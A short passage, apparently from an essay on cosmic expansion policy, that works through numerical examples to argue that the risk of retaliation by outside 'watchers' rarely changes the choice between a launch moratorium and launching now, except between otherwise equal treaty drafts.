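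Within that waiting period, the risk of retaliation seldom changes whether it is better to wait or launch. Suppose that, leaving watchers aside, a 50-year moratorium is better than launching now by one thousandth of the value of the whole future, or 1,000 parts in a million. If the moratorium also removed a retaliation risk of 50 in a million, its advantage would grow to 1,050 parts in a million, and waiting would still be better. If the moratorium were instead worse by one thousandth, perhaps because a rival would exploit it, removing the same risk would reduce its disadvantage to 950 parts in a million, and launching would still be better.

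The danger of retaliation reverses the decision only if the other considerations balance to within 50 parts in a million, or 1 part in a million at the low end of the range. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war between settlements nearly that precisely, so a government would rarely know that its decision was that close. It could more easily recognize a choice between two otherwise equally good treaty drafts, one of which exempted self-replicating scientific probes. The fear of watchers would then be reason enough to choose the draft without the exemption.
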